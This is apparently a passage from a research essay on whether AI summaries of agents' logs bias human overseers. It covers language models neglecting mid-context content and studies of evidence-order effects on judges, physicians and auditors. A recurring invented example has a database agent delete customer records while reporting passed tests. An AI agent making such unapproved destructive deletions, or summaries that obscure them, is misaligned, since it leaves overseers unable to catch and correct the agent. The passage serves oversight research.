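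These models belong to roughly the same generation, so age is a poor guide to how well a model uses the middle. All four are relatively cheap, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose them because organisations use such models for high-volume automated work, which includes summarising thousands of logs. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also got at most 20% of the inferences right when the facts were scattered near the two ends, which suggests that it struggled to combine separate facts wherever they were.

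The shape of the curve depends on the task. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models did worst in the middle on tasks about single words and whole paragraphs, but most did best in the middle when they had to supply a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to surface clues, such as repeated words and simple connectors, rather than better understanding. A flat or favourable curve on one task is therefore weak evidence about the curve on another.

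### Answering a question and writing a summary

All of these newer tests give the model a task with a known answer. A model asked to summarise the day's work, unlike one asked "Did the agent delete any customer records?", is not told what to look for. It has to detect the deletion, judge that it matters and fit it into the summary.

*OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in AI summaries of hospital records, measures how important each sentence in the record is separately from whether the summary includes it. It estimates each sentence's salience, the probability that a clinician would include its content in a summary, given the whole record. It then checks whether the AI summary states that content directly, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out. A salient sentence counts as an omission if the summary leaves its content out.

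A question-answering test can't show whether position affects a model's judgement of what is salient, because the question already specifies what to look for. Suppose a model can find a deletion in a log 98% of the time wherever it lies, but judges it worth reporting 90% of the time near the start and only 60% of the time in the middle. A question-answering test would show no position bias, yet the summary would mention the deletion 88% of the time when it was near the start and 59% of the time when it was in the middle.

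Those figures are invented, but judging importance is still hard for current models. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested seven models released by October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on ranking the sentences of 215 web pages by importance. It scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 when the sentences that readers had highlighted most are all at the top.

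| Method of ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Order of appearance on the page | 0.25 |
| Best single model (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.37 |
| Small model trained on readers' highlights | 0.43 |
| Half of the readers predicting the other half | 0.51 |

Highlights show what interests people who read web pages, and an overseer may need something else. The researchers also didn't move any text, so the scores don't measure position bias. They do show that a generally capable model's choice of what matters can differ from its readers'. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both did worse when the researchers asked them for the sentences a typical reader would highlight.

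A summary must also divide limited space among its contents, while an answer to a single question need not. Xu and colleagues gave an open-weight model, InternVL3.5-14B, four video clips but asked for a summary of only one at a time. Coverage of the previously weakest position rose by 2.9 points, although the summaries also grew longer. With two clips, coverage of the weaker position fell by 4.1 points. Some of the neglect with four clips may therefore arise from how the model allocates space, even if it has taken in all the material.

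Question-answering tests can also overstate the risk. The target maths problem appears only once, but an important event in a real log often leaves several traces. After the deletion, the log might contain a lower record count, a warning and a later check that reports missing customers. A summariser that overlooks step 1,500 could still detect the event from one of these later entries.

### A test that would settle the dispute

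To separate the effects of position and content, researchers would have to move identical content within real records and compare the summaries. Ma came close by reordering news articles, but the articles had at most 1,600 words each, and the measures compared whole texts without checking whether the summaries kept particular facts. Xu and colleagues tested newer models, but only on video. No published study appears to have tested position effects in text summaries by models from late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

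A direct test could use agents' logs, interviews or case files, each containing an event that human reviewers agree a summary should include. Researchers would place the event at perhaps five points in the record, leave everything else unchanged and ask a model for a summary, without mentioning the event in the prompt. If importance alone determines what models include, the event should appear in summaries equally often wherever it is placed, because moving it doesn't change its importance. If models neglect the middle, the event should appear less often when it is placed there. Running older and newer models on the same records would show whether the problem is fading.

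The researchers must choose an event they can move without changing the facts. Moving a backup from before a deletion to after it would change what the agent did, so a good summary should change too. Self-contained items, such as unrelated jobs in a log or separate witness statements in a case file, avoid this problem. A model's summaries also vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers would need several summaries of each version to tell the effect of position from ordinary variation.

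The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose summaries mention the event 80% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes in the middle. Researchers would need about 290 independent summaries for each position to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zhang et al. and Xu et al. used far fewer cases per condition. Comparing different versions of the same record could reduce the number needed.

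Checking the summaries automatically would be difficult. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested a method that changes a fact in the source to see whether the summary depends on it. They used 80 matched pairs, each with one case where the summary covered the fact and one where it didn't. After they adjusted for rephrasing, the method scored the covered fact above the omitted one only 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human checkers would have an easier job in the proposed test because they would know which event to look for.

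## The case that the order of evidence sways people, experts included

Even a summary that covers the whole record has to present the facts in some order. Much of what psychologists know about how that order affects readers comes from experiments about criminal cases, in which some people read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. In most of these experiments, the two groups reach different final judgements, usually giving more weight to the evidence they read last.

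### Judges and lawyers reading real cases

An experiment in Poland comes closest to an overseer's work, because the participants judged summaries of real case files and two-thirds of them were legal professionals. For *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. The judges averaged 14 years of experience. Everyone read the same six cases, taken from court files on crimes committed between 2000 and 2015.

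Each summary stated the charge and then gave two parts, one pointing to guilt and one to innocence. Every participant read three cases with the incriminating part last and three with the exonerating part last. Which cases had which order varied from person to person, so the team could compare ratings of the same case in both orders. After reading both parts, participants rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

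Participants gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The groups did not differ significantly, but the result was close (p = 0.073), and with so few prosecutors and attorneys the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study is good evidence that legal training doesn't remove the effect, but it doesn't settle whether training reduces it.

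The effect also varied widely between cases. It was largest, at 0.29, in a case where police searched a man and found a white and yellow powder. In the incriminating part, a quick test indicated amphetamine and the man confessed to buying some. In the exonerating part, a laboratory found that the powder was a different substance, which was not on the list of banned drugs. The laboratory result should outweigh the quick test whichever comes first. In a case about a stolen phone, order made no difference. The two parts of that summary disagreed mainly about whether one thief or two had taken the phone, and Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that readers found it easier to consider the parts together because they weren't really opposed.

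Some of the effect in the drug case could come from a sensible inference. People expect a file to follow the order of events, so a reader who comes to the quick test after the laboratory report may assume the test was done later. A summary of an agent's log could lead readers to the same mistake if it listed the passed tests after the deletion without saying when they ran.

The participants received the cases as printed booklets in sealed envelopes, read them wherever they liked and returned them about two weeks later, so nobody could check that they had read the two parts in the intended order. But ignoring the order would probably have hidden an order effect rather than created one. The participants could also look back at the first part before they gave a rating, as an overseer can with a one-page summary, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

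The study has other weaknesses that matter more. The first author, a lawyer, found the participants through his professional network. The team did not preregister the study by publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, and it chose cases in which it thought the biases were likely to appear. The experiment therefore shows that order can sway judges, but not how much it does so in the average case.

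To check the result under supervision, the team gave the same booklets to 52 psychology students in a classroom, and the order effect appeared again. Three weeks later, returning students reread the cases with the names changed, and for each case the team switched either the order of the parts or the rating procedure. Many students recognised the cases, but their ratings still depended on the order, though the evidence for the effect was weaker (p = 0.04).

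### Giving an opinion halfway through

In three of the six cases, each participant in the main experiment also rated guilt after the first part. Under Bayes' rule this should make no difference, since stating an opinion adds no evidence. Yet it pushed the final rating further in the direction of the second part, an effect Wojciechowski and colleagues call the evaluation bias. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) gives the human averages on the original scale from 1 to 10.

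| Procedure | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, at the end | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Ratings halfway and at the end | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Giving a rating halfway through roughly doubled the effect of order, from 9% of the scale's range to 20%. One might have expected it to reduce the effect, by making people defend the opinion they had just written down.

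The team had predicted the result using a theory of judgement based on the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but not its physics. In this theory, an undecided reader has no settled opinion until someone asks for one. Answering "probably guilty" both reports and changes the reader's state of mind, and the second part of the case then affects that changed state.

According to the theory, order effects and the evaluation bias both arise when people process evidence in this way. The team therefore checked whether the cases with larger order effects also had a larger evaluation bias, and found a strong correlation of 0.84 across the six cases. But it measured the order effect only in cases with a halfway rating, and the two measures then overlap:

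evaluation bias = (order effect with a halfway rating − order effect without one) / 2

With the averages in the table, this gives (1.77 − 0.84) / 2, or about 0.47 points on the rating scale. Because both measures use the same ratings, they would probably correlate somewhat even if the two effects had separate causes. When the team calculated the order effect from all the ratings, the correlation was no longer significant.

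The evidence for the evaluation bias is weaker than the evidence for the order effect. The bias reappeared in the students' first session but not in the second. If it is real, it matters for staged reviews, which include judgements partway through. A reviewer who rates the database job's progress at noon might then give too much weight to passed tests that evening if the noon report was worrying, or to a failure that evening if the noon report was reassuring.

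### From ratings to decisions

An overseer usually has to approve or reject something, so a change in opinion matters only if it changes the decision. The experiments give conflicting results on how often that happens.

In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues had 407 law students read about the murder of a taxi driver. The students then received two sets of evidence, one incriminating and one exonerating, with two items in each. The items were an eyewitness identification, a hair comparison, a shoeprint comparison and security camera footage, and each had an incriminating and an exonerating version. Students who received the incriminating set last rated the likelihood of guilt about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than students who received it first. The researchers had expected the first set to have more influence.

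The order of the evidence did not significantly change how many students would have convicted. It also did not change how important they said each kind of evidence had been, so they were probably unaware that the last items had influenced them more.

Two other groups received incriminating and exonerating items in alternation. Their final averages were 54.6 when the last item was incriminating and 42.7 when it was exonerating. This difference was not among the planned comparisons, but it suggests that the last item may have extra influence when the two kinds of evidence alternate.

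Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, did find an effect on verdicts. They tested whether it matters who speaks last at a trial. In American federal courts the prosecution may answer the defence's closing argument, while German law gives the defendant the last word. In their second experiment, 332 people read twelve pieces of information on a screen, one at a time and without being able to go back, then decided whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe.

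About half of the participants gave a provisional verdict midway. In this group, 33% convicted in the end when the exonerating evidence came last, 45% when the researchers mixed the two kinds, and 58% when the incriminating evidence came last. The average estimate of the probability of guilt rose much less, from 53% to 64%. In a first experiment, which had 221 participants and compared only two of the three orders, order affected the estimates, but its direct effect on verdicts was not significant.

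A yes-or-no decision can hide a change of opinion or magnify it. Someone who convicts only when they put the probability of guilt above 90% will acquit at both 42% and 52%, while someone close to their threshold may switch after a small change. So order is likely to matter most to an overseer's decision in close cases. A reviewer who would reject any job with unapproved deletions will do so wherever the deletion appears in the summary, as long as the summary describes it clearly.

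In the provisional verdicts, 60% of participants who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilt, compared with 12% of those who had seen only exonerating evidence. By the end, the group that had seen the exonerating evidence first was more likely to favour guilt. Giving a provisional verdict did not make the order effect any larger, which conflicts with the Polish result on the evaluation bias. Unlike the Polish study, Engel and colleagues' study used a single case and asked for a verdict instead of a rating, and the evaluation bias may depend on such details.

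The order of evidence has changed the verdicts of experienced decision-makers too. For *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*, Enescu and Kuhn (2012) sent a 20-minute film of a mock trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. The defendant was a driver accused of injuring a motorcyclist and failing in his duties after the accident. A forensic expert linked paint from the car to the motorcycle, a friend gave the driver an alibi, and a teacher who didn't know him reported seeing a car of a different colour. The film had six versions, one for each possible order of the three witnesses.

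The judges convicted significantly less often when the teacher appeared last. As with the law students, the value they said they placed on each testimony did not explain the effect of its position. But only 208 judges (11%) replied, leaving 24 to 42 for each version, and about half of them were lay judges with no legal studies. The effect also depended on one witness, so it does not show that testimony in general carries more weight when it comes last.

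Similar evidence comes from medicine. In an experiment by Bergus and colleagues (1998), family physicians diagnosed a patient from laboratory results and physical examination findings. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, the physicians gave more weight to whichever came last, but a later team that changed the format of a related task found no order effect.

### How large the effects are

Some of the experiments asked for a probability, so their results can go on one scale. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2002), which Wojciechowski and colleagues describe, people imagined themselves as jurors and read a strong prosecution case and a weak defence. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, had people judge a case loosely based on Sally Clark's. The table includes only participants who gave a judgement after every item, because order had no significant effect on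 those who judged each side's evidence as a whole. The last column gives the effect of order as a factor that multiplies the odds of guilt, as evidence does in Bayes' rule.

| Experiment | Average estimate, exonerating evidence last | Average estimate, incriminating evidence last | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 72% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Maegherman and colleagues | 42.3% | 52.5% | 1.5 |
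| Engel and colleagues, second experiment, no provisional verdict | 54% | 69% | 1.9 |
| Qiao and Lagnado, judgement after every item | 48% | 67% | 2.2 |

In the law students' case, for example, the odds rise from 42.3/57.7 to 52.5/47.5, a factor of about 1.5. In the invented example of the database agent, the passed tests halved the odds that the work deserved rejection. A change of order that shifted the odds by a factor of 2 could cancel the effect of the tests, but it would be far too weak to cancel the effect of the deletion, which multiplied the odds by 12.

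Order can also account for only a small part of the error in people's judgments. According to Engel and colleagues, the evidence in the safe case puts the probability of guilt above 99.9%. Their participants' average estimates stayed below 70% in every order, so something other than order had a larger effect in making them underrate the evidence.

### When the first impression wins

Other experiments have found primacy. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a list of a stranger's traits and found that the first traits shaped their impression most. When good traits came first, people played down the bad ones that followed. Enescu and Kuhn suggest that trials produce recency more often because a trial concerns a particular event, while traits are stable qualities of a person. If so, a summary that opens by calling an agent careful and reliable may create a stronger first impression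 than one that opens with something the agent did.

Primacy has also appeared in mock trials. In Donald Pennington's (1982) experiment, jurors in a rape case acquitted more often when the strongest defence witnesses came first and the prosecution's followed immediately. With an overnight break between the two sides, the side that came last had the advantage. Pennington attributed this to jurors forgetting some of the earlier arguments. A reviewer who reads a single page in one sitting has no such break. Stone (1969) asked mock jurors for a tentative verdict after each side and found that the side they read first had the advantage.

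The usual explanation for primacy is that people form an early hypothesis and then judge later evidence by how well it fits. *Elasticity in evaluations of criminal evidence* describes earlier experiments in which investigators considered evidence less reliable when it contradicted the leading theory of a case. This happened more with witness testimony than with DNA, because testimony leaves more room for interpretation. Vague wording in a summary could leave similar room. A reviewer who already believes the agent did well can easily fit "cleaned up the data" into that belief, but would find it harder to explain away "deleted 400 customer records".

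How much an early hypothesis sways people may depend on what it is. Maegherman and colleagues cite an experiment by Marksteiner and colleagues (2011) with police trainees. Trainees who began by suspecting the defendant rated incriminating evidence as more reliable than exonerating evidence, while those who began by believing in his innocence rated the two as equally reliable. A reassuring first line and an alarming one may therefore not have equal and opposite effects on an overseer.

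Early and late evidence can also influence people in different ways. Charman and colleagues (2016) gave people DNA evidence and an alibi in both orders. The first item affected how people evaluated the second, but the second had more influence on their overall judgement of guilt. A reviewer might likewise read the deletion more charitably because the summary began with a sensible plan, and still give too much weight to the last line.

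Engel and colleagues directly measured how far people adjust their reading of evidence to fit a conclusion. Before the safe case, participants judged similar clues in everyday stories, such as how strongly a confident witness shows that a particular person brought flowers for a colleague. After the verdict, they judged the clues again as evidence in the case. Their ratings had moved towards their own verdict by about 4% to 5% of the scale. The shift was about the same size in every order, so people fitted the evidence to their conclusion whether or not the early evidence had suggested it. In the published version of the study, *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) accept that this kind of reasoning could produce either primacy or recency.

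One result suggested that early opinions lasted. Participants who leaned towards guilt midway later gave estimates about 24 points higher than those who leaned towards innocence, after allowing for the order of the evidence. Their early opinion may have affected how they interpreted the later evidence, or some people may have found the case against the employee more convincing throughout.

Studies of judges are similarly ambiguous. Maegherman and colleagues summarise work by Schünemann (1983) in which judges convicted more often if they had received more incriminating information before the trial, even though all of them had the same case file. This suggests that early information matters, but the judges differed in what they had been told as well as when they were told it.

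Later evidence can also override a first impression that formed quickly. In 1938 Weld and Roff read statements from a real trial to 50 people and asked for a judgement after each one. Enescu and Kuhn report that 33 of the 50 thought the defendant guilty after hearing only the charge. The final judgements still depended most on the last witnesses, whichever side those witnesses supported.

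## The case that human order effects depend on how the judgement is asked for

Experiments on the order of evidence have produced conflicting results about whether the first or the last items count for more. One explanation is that they used different response modes, the term psychologists use for how a judgement is asked for. In some experiments, people give step-by-step judgements, stating their opinion after every item. In others, they give an end-of-sequence judgement, a single opinion after seeing everything. A reviewer who reads a one-page summary and then approves or rejects the work gives an end-of-sequence judgement, so recency effects from step-by-step experiments may not apply.

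### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out this explanation in 1992 in their belief-adjustment model. They assumed that people keep a running opinion and adjust it for each new item:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

Beliefs run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When people judge whether each item counts for or against a claim, the reference point is 0 and the value of an item lies between −1 and +1. The weight depends on which way the item points:

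weight for negative evidence = sensitivity × old belief

weight for positive evidence = sensitivity × (1 − old belief)

Sensitivity to evidence runs from 0, for someone who ignores it, to 1, for someone who responds to it fully. Under these rules, someone with a strong belief loses more confidence from bad news, and gains less from good news, than someone with a weaker belief. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

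Suppose a reviewer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the database agent did its work properly. The passed tests have a value of +0.4 and the deletion −0.4, and the reviewer is fully sensitive to both.

| | Tests, then deletion | Deletion, then tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the first item | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30 |
| After the second item | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

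The last item has more influence in both orders. The deletion lowers the belief by 0.28 when it follows good news, but by 0.20 when it comes first. Under Bayes' rule, the reviewer would end at the same belief in either order.

The size of the gap follows from a little algebra. With full sensitivity, a positive item of strength a multiplies the distance between the belief and 1 by (1 − a), and a negative item of strength b multiplies the belief itself by (1 − b). For a starting belief S, the two final beliefs are:

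positive item last: 1 − (1 − a) × [1 − S × (1 − b)]

negative item last: (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − S) × (1 − a)]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a × b, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the example. The starting belief cancels out, so a trusting reviewer and a suspicious one would show the same gap. The gap is largest when two strong items conflict. If both items point the same way, their order makes no difference. For example, a reviewer who starts at 0.50 and sees items with values of +0.4 and +0.2 ends at 0.76 in either order.

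*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested some of these predictions. People gave more weight to later items when the evidence conflicted, and this recency effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. It persisted even after training meant to help them understand the task.

### How a single judgement can favour the first item

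If a reader combines all the evidence and adjusts an existing opinion once, order has no effect. But a reader who starts with no opinion may use the first item as an anchor and then adjust once for everything else, which can give the first item more influence than later ones.

Suppose readers see four items, two worth +0.4 and two worth −0.4, with each pair kept together. A reader who starts at 0.5 and updates after each item ends at 0.30 if the negative pair comes last and at 0.70 if the positive pair does, which is a recency effect. Another reader forms an opinion of 0.70 from a positive first item, then adjusts once by the average of the other three, about −0.13, and ends at 0.61. With the order reversed, this reader starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.39, so the effect is primacy. That result depends on averaging. If the reader added the three values instead, the final beliefs would be 0.42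 and 0.58, which is recency again.

Hogarth and Einhorn made an exception for complex tasks. They expected people to form a running opinion in these tasks even when nobody asked for one, because combining many items at once is hard. Arnold, Collier and colleagues explain in *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias* (2000) that complexity in the model depends on how familiar the task is and how much information it involves. For long series, the model predicts a pull towards primacy in both response modes, because people respond less to new items as the series goes on. Its predictions for conflicting evidence are as follows.

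| Series | Task | One judgement at the end | Judgement after every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (2 to 12 items) | Simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short (2 to 12 items) | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple or complex | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

*The primacy order effect in complex decision making* (Rey, Le Goff and colleagues, 2020) reports a result that fits the bottom row. Participants received 48 sentences describing four cars and then chose the one they would prefer to buy. Early information had more influence on their choice.

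The line between simple and complex is much less clear than the table suggests. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, note that Hogarth and Einhorn placed a study with items of about 23 words between simple and difficult. They also cite Kennedy (1993), who classed a task with eight items of about 13 words as simple for auditors but complex for business students. If researchers decide how complex a task was only after seeing the results, they can fit either primacy or recency into the table. The model is therefore easier to test on step-by-step judgements of short series, for which it predicts recency regardless of complexity.

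### Both response modes in one experiment

Qiao and Lagnado compared the two response modes directly. They gave 159 people, recruited online, four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence from the same criminal case. One group judged the defendant's guilt after every item. The other, which the researchers call end-of-sequence, judged it after reading each side's four items as a set, so its members gave two judgements rather than one.

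The recency effect reported earlier (48% versus 67%) came from the group that judged step by step, whose verdicts also depended on the order. In the other group, order made no reliable difference to either measure. The researchers tested whether response mode changed the effect of order across the midpoint and final judgements, and found that it did (p = 0.005). This result is stronger evidence that the order effect depends on response mode than a significant effect in only one group would be.

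In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a set. Final estimates were 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, a difference that was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado concluded that recency arises when people process the latest evidence step by step, not just because it is the latest.

The second study was too small to show that the effect had disappeared. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 15 points towards recency to 4 points towards primacy. The study also had no group that judged everything step by step, so the comparison relies on the first study.

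The results support the idea that response mode matters, but they contradict the model's table of predictions. By Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, eight items about an unfamiliar criminal case make a complex task, so even people who judged the evidence in sets should have shown recency. Giving a judgement between the two sets should have made recency even more likely, because the model can treat each set as one large item. These people showed no recency, and they also showed no primacy, which the model predicts for a simple task. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the case may not have been demanding enough to make people resort to a running opinion.

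They also examined whether people's judgements agreed with their own views of the evidence. Participants estimated how likely each item or set would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. The researchers put these answers into Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have concluded. Step-by-step judges stayed fairly close to the calculated values, but those who judged in sets and read the defence last put guilt at 50% on average when their own answers implied 63%. In the second study the figures were 55% and 70%.

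A judgement that depends less on order is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The step-by-step judges could follow Bayes' rule fairly well and still disagree according to the order, because the rule gives the same answer in both orders only if each item keeps the same strength. If people consider the same item stronger when it comes later, they can update consistently at each step and still reach different conclusions. The comparison also left out the first judgement, so some of the difference could have started there.

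### Building a story from the evidence

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed another explanation of how people reach a single judgement. In their story model, jurors build a causal account of what happened rather than adding up items for and against guilt, and evidence influences the verdict through its place in that account. An item that explains why someone acted can matter a great deal wherever it appears, so which side speaks last should make little difference.

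The story model still allows for another kind of order effect. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues' account of the research, people reached stronger and more confident conclusions when the evidence was presented in story order. People who gave only a final judgement were also more likely to reason from an explanation than those who updated item by item. Pennington and Hastie warned that people judging the whole case may forget or play down evidence that doesn't fit their story. Qiao and Lagnado suggest this may be one reason why judgements of whole sets of evidence departed from Bayes' rule, but they didn't ask participants to explain their reasoning, so their experiment can't show whether anyone built a story.

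This suggests a risk for reviewers that the belief-adjustment model leaves out. A chronological summary of the database job might report that the agent found incomplete records, removed them, finished the import and passed its tests. This reads as a coherent story about solving a problem, with the deletion as one step in the solution. A summary that listed the deletion under "data lost" would separate it from that story. The two summaries could contain the same facts and put the deletion equally far down the page, yet leave the reader with different impressions.

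### Doctors and patients

Medical experiments offer some of the best evidence both for recency in step-by-step judgements and against the importance of response mode. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent 400 US family physicians a questionnaire about a young woman with pain when urinating, and 315 returned usable answers. The history and physical examination pointed to a urinary tract infection, while the laboratory results did not. The physicians estimated the probability of infection after each piece of information.

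Both groups began at about 67%. The group that received the laboratory results last ended at 50.9%, and the group that received the history and examination last ended at 59.1%. The researchers calculated that the history and examination counted for more in the group that received them last. This kind of change could explain Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step results.

But an earlier experiment found a recency effect even when people gave only a final judgement. In Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, family physicians read about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance, a normal brain scan and a history of lung cancer. They estimated the probabilities of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of the blood supply to the brain. They considered a transient ischaemic attack less likely when the cancer history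 came last, whether they gave one final estimate or several along the way. The effect appeared among both more and less experienced physicians.

Chapman and colleagues concluded that the result was inconsistent with the model, which they took to predict primacy for a single final estimate. A defender of the model could reply that diagnosis is a complex task, for which the table predicts recency in both groups. That would reconcile the result with the model, but it would also weaken the hope that a single judgement protects against order effects, since much of the work that overseers review is at least as complex as diagnosis.

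Bergus and Levin (2002), in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, gave 685 people in doctors' waiting rooms a brochure about one of three treatments for narrowed neck arteries. People who read about aspirin lowered their rating of it by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the risks came last and by 5.2 points when the benefits came last. They were also less likely to consent when the risks came last. Order made no difference for the other two treatments, both high-risk surgeries.

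In *Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search*, Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) tried to reproduce the aspirin result. They showed 152 students the risks and benefits of four low-risk treatments, including aspirin. Each treatment's three risks and three benefits appeared on one screen in two lists, either side by side or one above the other. The order had no consistent effect on how the students rated the treatments. It had a significant effect in one of eight tests, according to their earlier report on the same experiments, *The role of presentation order and orientation on information search and evaluations* (2017).

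Heard and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. First, their lists of risks and benefits were equally long, whereas the original brochure seems to have said more about the risks. Second, six short items are easy to hold in mind together. Third, the patients in the waiting rooms had rated the treatment before reading about its risks and benefits, and may then have adjusted that rating step by step, while the students had not rated it beforehand. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell from the failure to find an effect which of them mattered.

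Even the direction of the order effect is unsettled. In a similar study, *"Order effect" in the provision of medication information*, people rated a medication more favourably when the positive information came first. This primacy effect is the opposite of the result for aspirin.

### The mixed record in auditing

Researchers have tested the model on auditors more than on most other professionals, perhaps because auditors' work closely resembles the process it describes. Auditors collect evidence piece by piece, form an opinion and revise it. A more senior auditor then reviews the file as a whole, much like an overseer reading a summary.

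Koch and colleagues studied both kinds of work with experienced auditors from a large firm in Germany. The auditors read about a company in financial trouble and estimated its chance of staying in business for the next twelve months. They then received further evidence, half positive and half negative. In the first experiment, 161 auditors revised their estimate after each of four items. Those who read the positive items last raised their estimate by 8.4 points on average, and those who read the negative items last lowered it by 4.0, a gap of 12.4 points.

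The auditors also showed the contrast effect the model depends on. Among auditors who scored lower on a test of how sceptically they examine evidence, the positive items raised the estimate by 30.3 points when they followed the negative items and by 21.6 when they came first. The recency effect was smaller among high scorers (7.6 points) than among low scorers (16.5), though the evidence that scepticism made the difference was weak (p = 0.087).

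In the second experiment, 92 auditors gave an initial estimate, received eight items together and then gave one final estimate. The gap was 11.7 points, almost as large as in the step-by-step experiment, which suggests that asking for a single judgement isn't enough to prevent recency. But the experiments differed in more than response mode. For the second, the researchers used twice as many items and made them about 50% longer, so that the task would be complex enough for recency to appear. The initial estimate may also have contributed, as Heard and colleagues suggest it did with the patients.

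Kennedy also used eight items and a single final judgement, but found no recency among auditors. Koch and colleagues attribute this to length. Kennedy's items totalled a little over 100 words and had no background story, while theirs totalled about 580 words, in addition to a set of accounts. On this view, auditors can take in eight short facts together but handle eight paragraphs one at a time.

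Other auditing studies show no obvious pattern. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, found recency when auditors revised their opinion of a company's internal controls after each item, and the effect was no smaller among more experienced auditors. In *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments* (2000), 70 auditors showed no order effect when they judged how prone a company's accounts were to error. The paper suggests that they were cautious whatever the order because underestimating a risk has serious consequences. Trotman (2000) reviewed the field and called the results mixed, even after two new studies. Experience with the client's industry reduced recency in Koch and colleagues' first experiment but not in their second.

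### One page, read at a sitting

A one-page summary of an agent's work might contain ten items in 400 to 500 words. The reviewer usually reads it in a few minutes, gives one judgement and can look back at any line. No experiment described here reproduces all these conditions, but in several, participants gave a single judgement on a fairly short text. The table also includes the experiment by Engel and colleagues on theft from a safe, but only the participants who gave no provisional verdict.

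| Experiment | Readers | Material | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Auditors | Eight items, about 100 words | None found |
| Heard and colleagues | Students | Six short items on one screen | None consistent |
| Koch and colleagues, second experiment | Auditors | Eight items, about 580 words, plus background | Recency, 11.7 points |
| Chapman and colleagues | Physicians | A patient's case | Recency |
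| Engel and colleagues | Lay people | Twelve items, shown one at a time | Recency, 15 points |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Legal professionals and lay people | Case summaries in two parts | Recency, 9% of the scale |

The experiments without a clear effect used the shortest and simplest material, which roughly fits the model's exception for complex tasks. A full page of prose is closer in length to Koch and colleagues' material than to Kennedy's. The best guess is therefore that a dense page about unfamiliar work can produce some recency, while a short list of plain facts produces little or none. This guess is tentative because the six experiments behind it also differ in their readers, subjects and measures, and because Qiao and Lagnado's participants, who judged four items at a time, showed no reliable effect.

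Primacy seems less likely than the table of predictions might suggest. The model predicts it when the first item supplies the reader's starting opinion, but most reviewers already have one. A reviewer who has approved the same agent's work every day for a month expects it to be sound. For them, the model predicts no order effect if they consider the items together, and recency if they consider them one at a time. A reviewer seeing an agent for the first time is more likely to anchor on the opening line.

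Keeping the page in view should help, because the reviewer doesn't need a running opinion to avoid forgetting earlier items, but it doesn't ensure that every item gets equal attention. Heard and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 44 of their students and found that most read all of one list before turning to the other, starting at the top or on the left. Students divided their time about equally when the benefits came first, but spent about 60% of it on the risks when the risks came first. After allowing for reading order and switching between the lists, the researchers found that students who spent more of their time on the benefits rated the treatments slightly higher. A deletion reported at the top of a summary might therefore get more of a reviewer's attention, even if the order had no direct effect on the decision.

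These students could no longer see the lists when they answered, and Engel and colleagues' participants could not go back to earlier items. The Polish judges and lawyers could look back and still showed recency, but nobody observed how they read. The effect of keeping the text in view is therefore largely unmeasured.

How an organisation collects the decision may also matter. If reviewers have to rate each item on the approval form before making the final decision, they are giving step-by-step judgements, even though the whole summary fits on one page.

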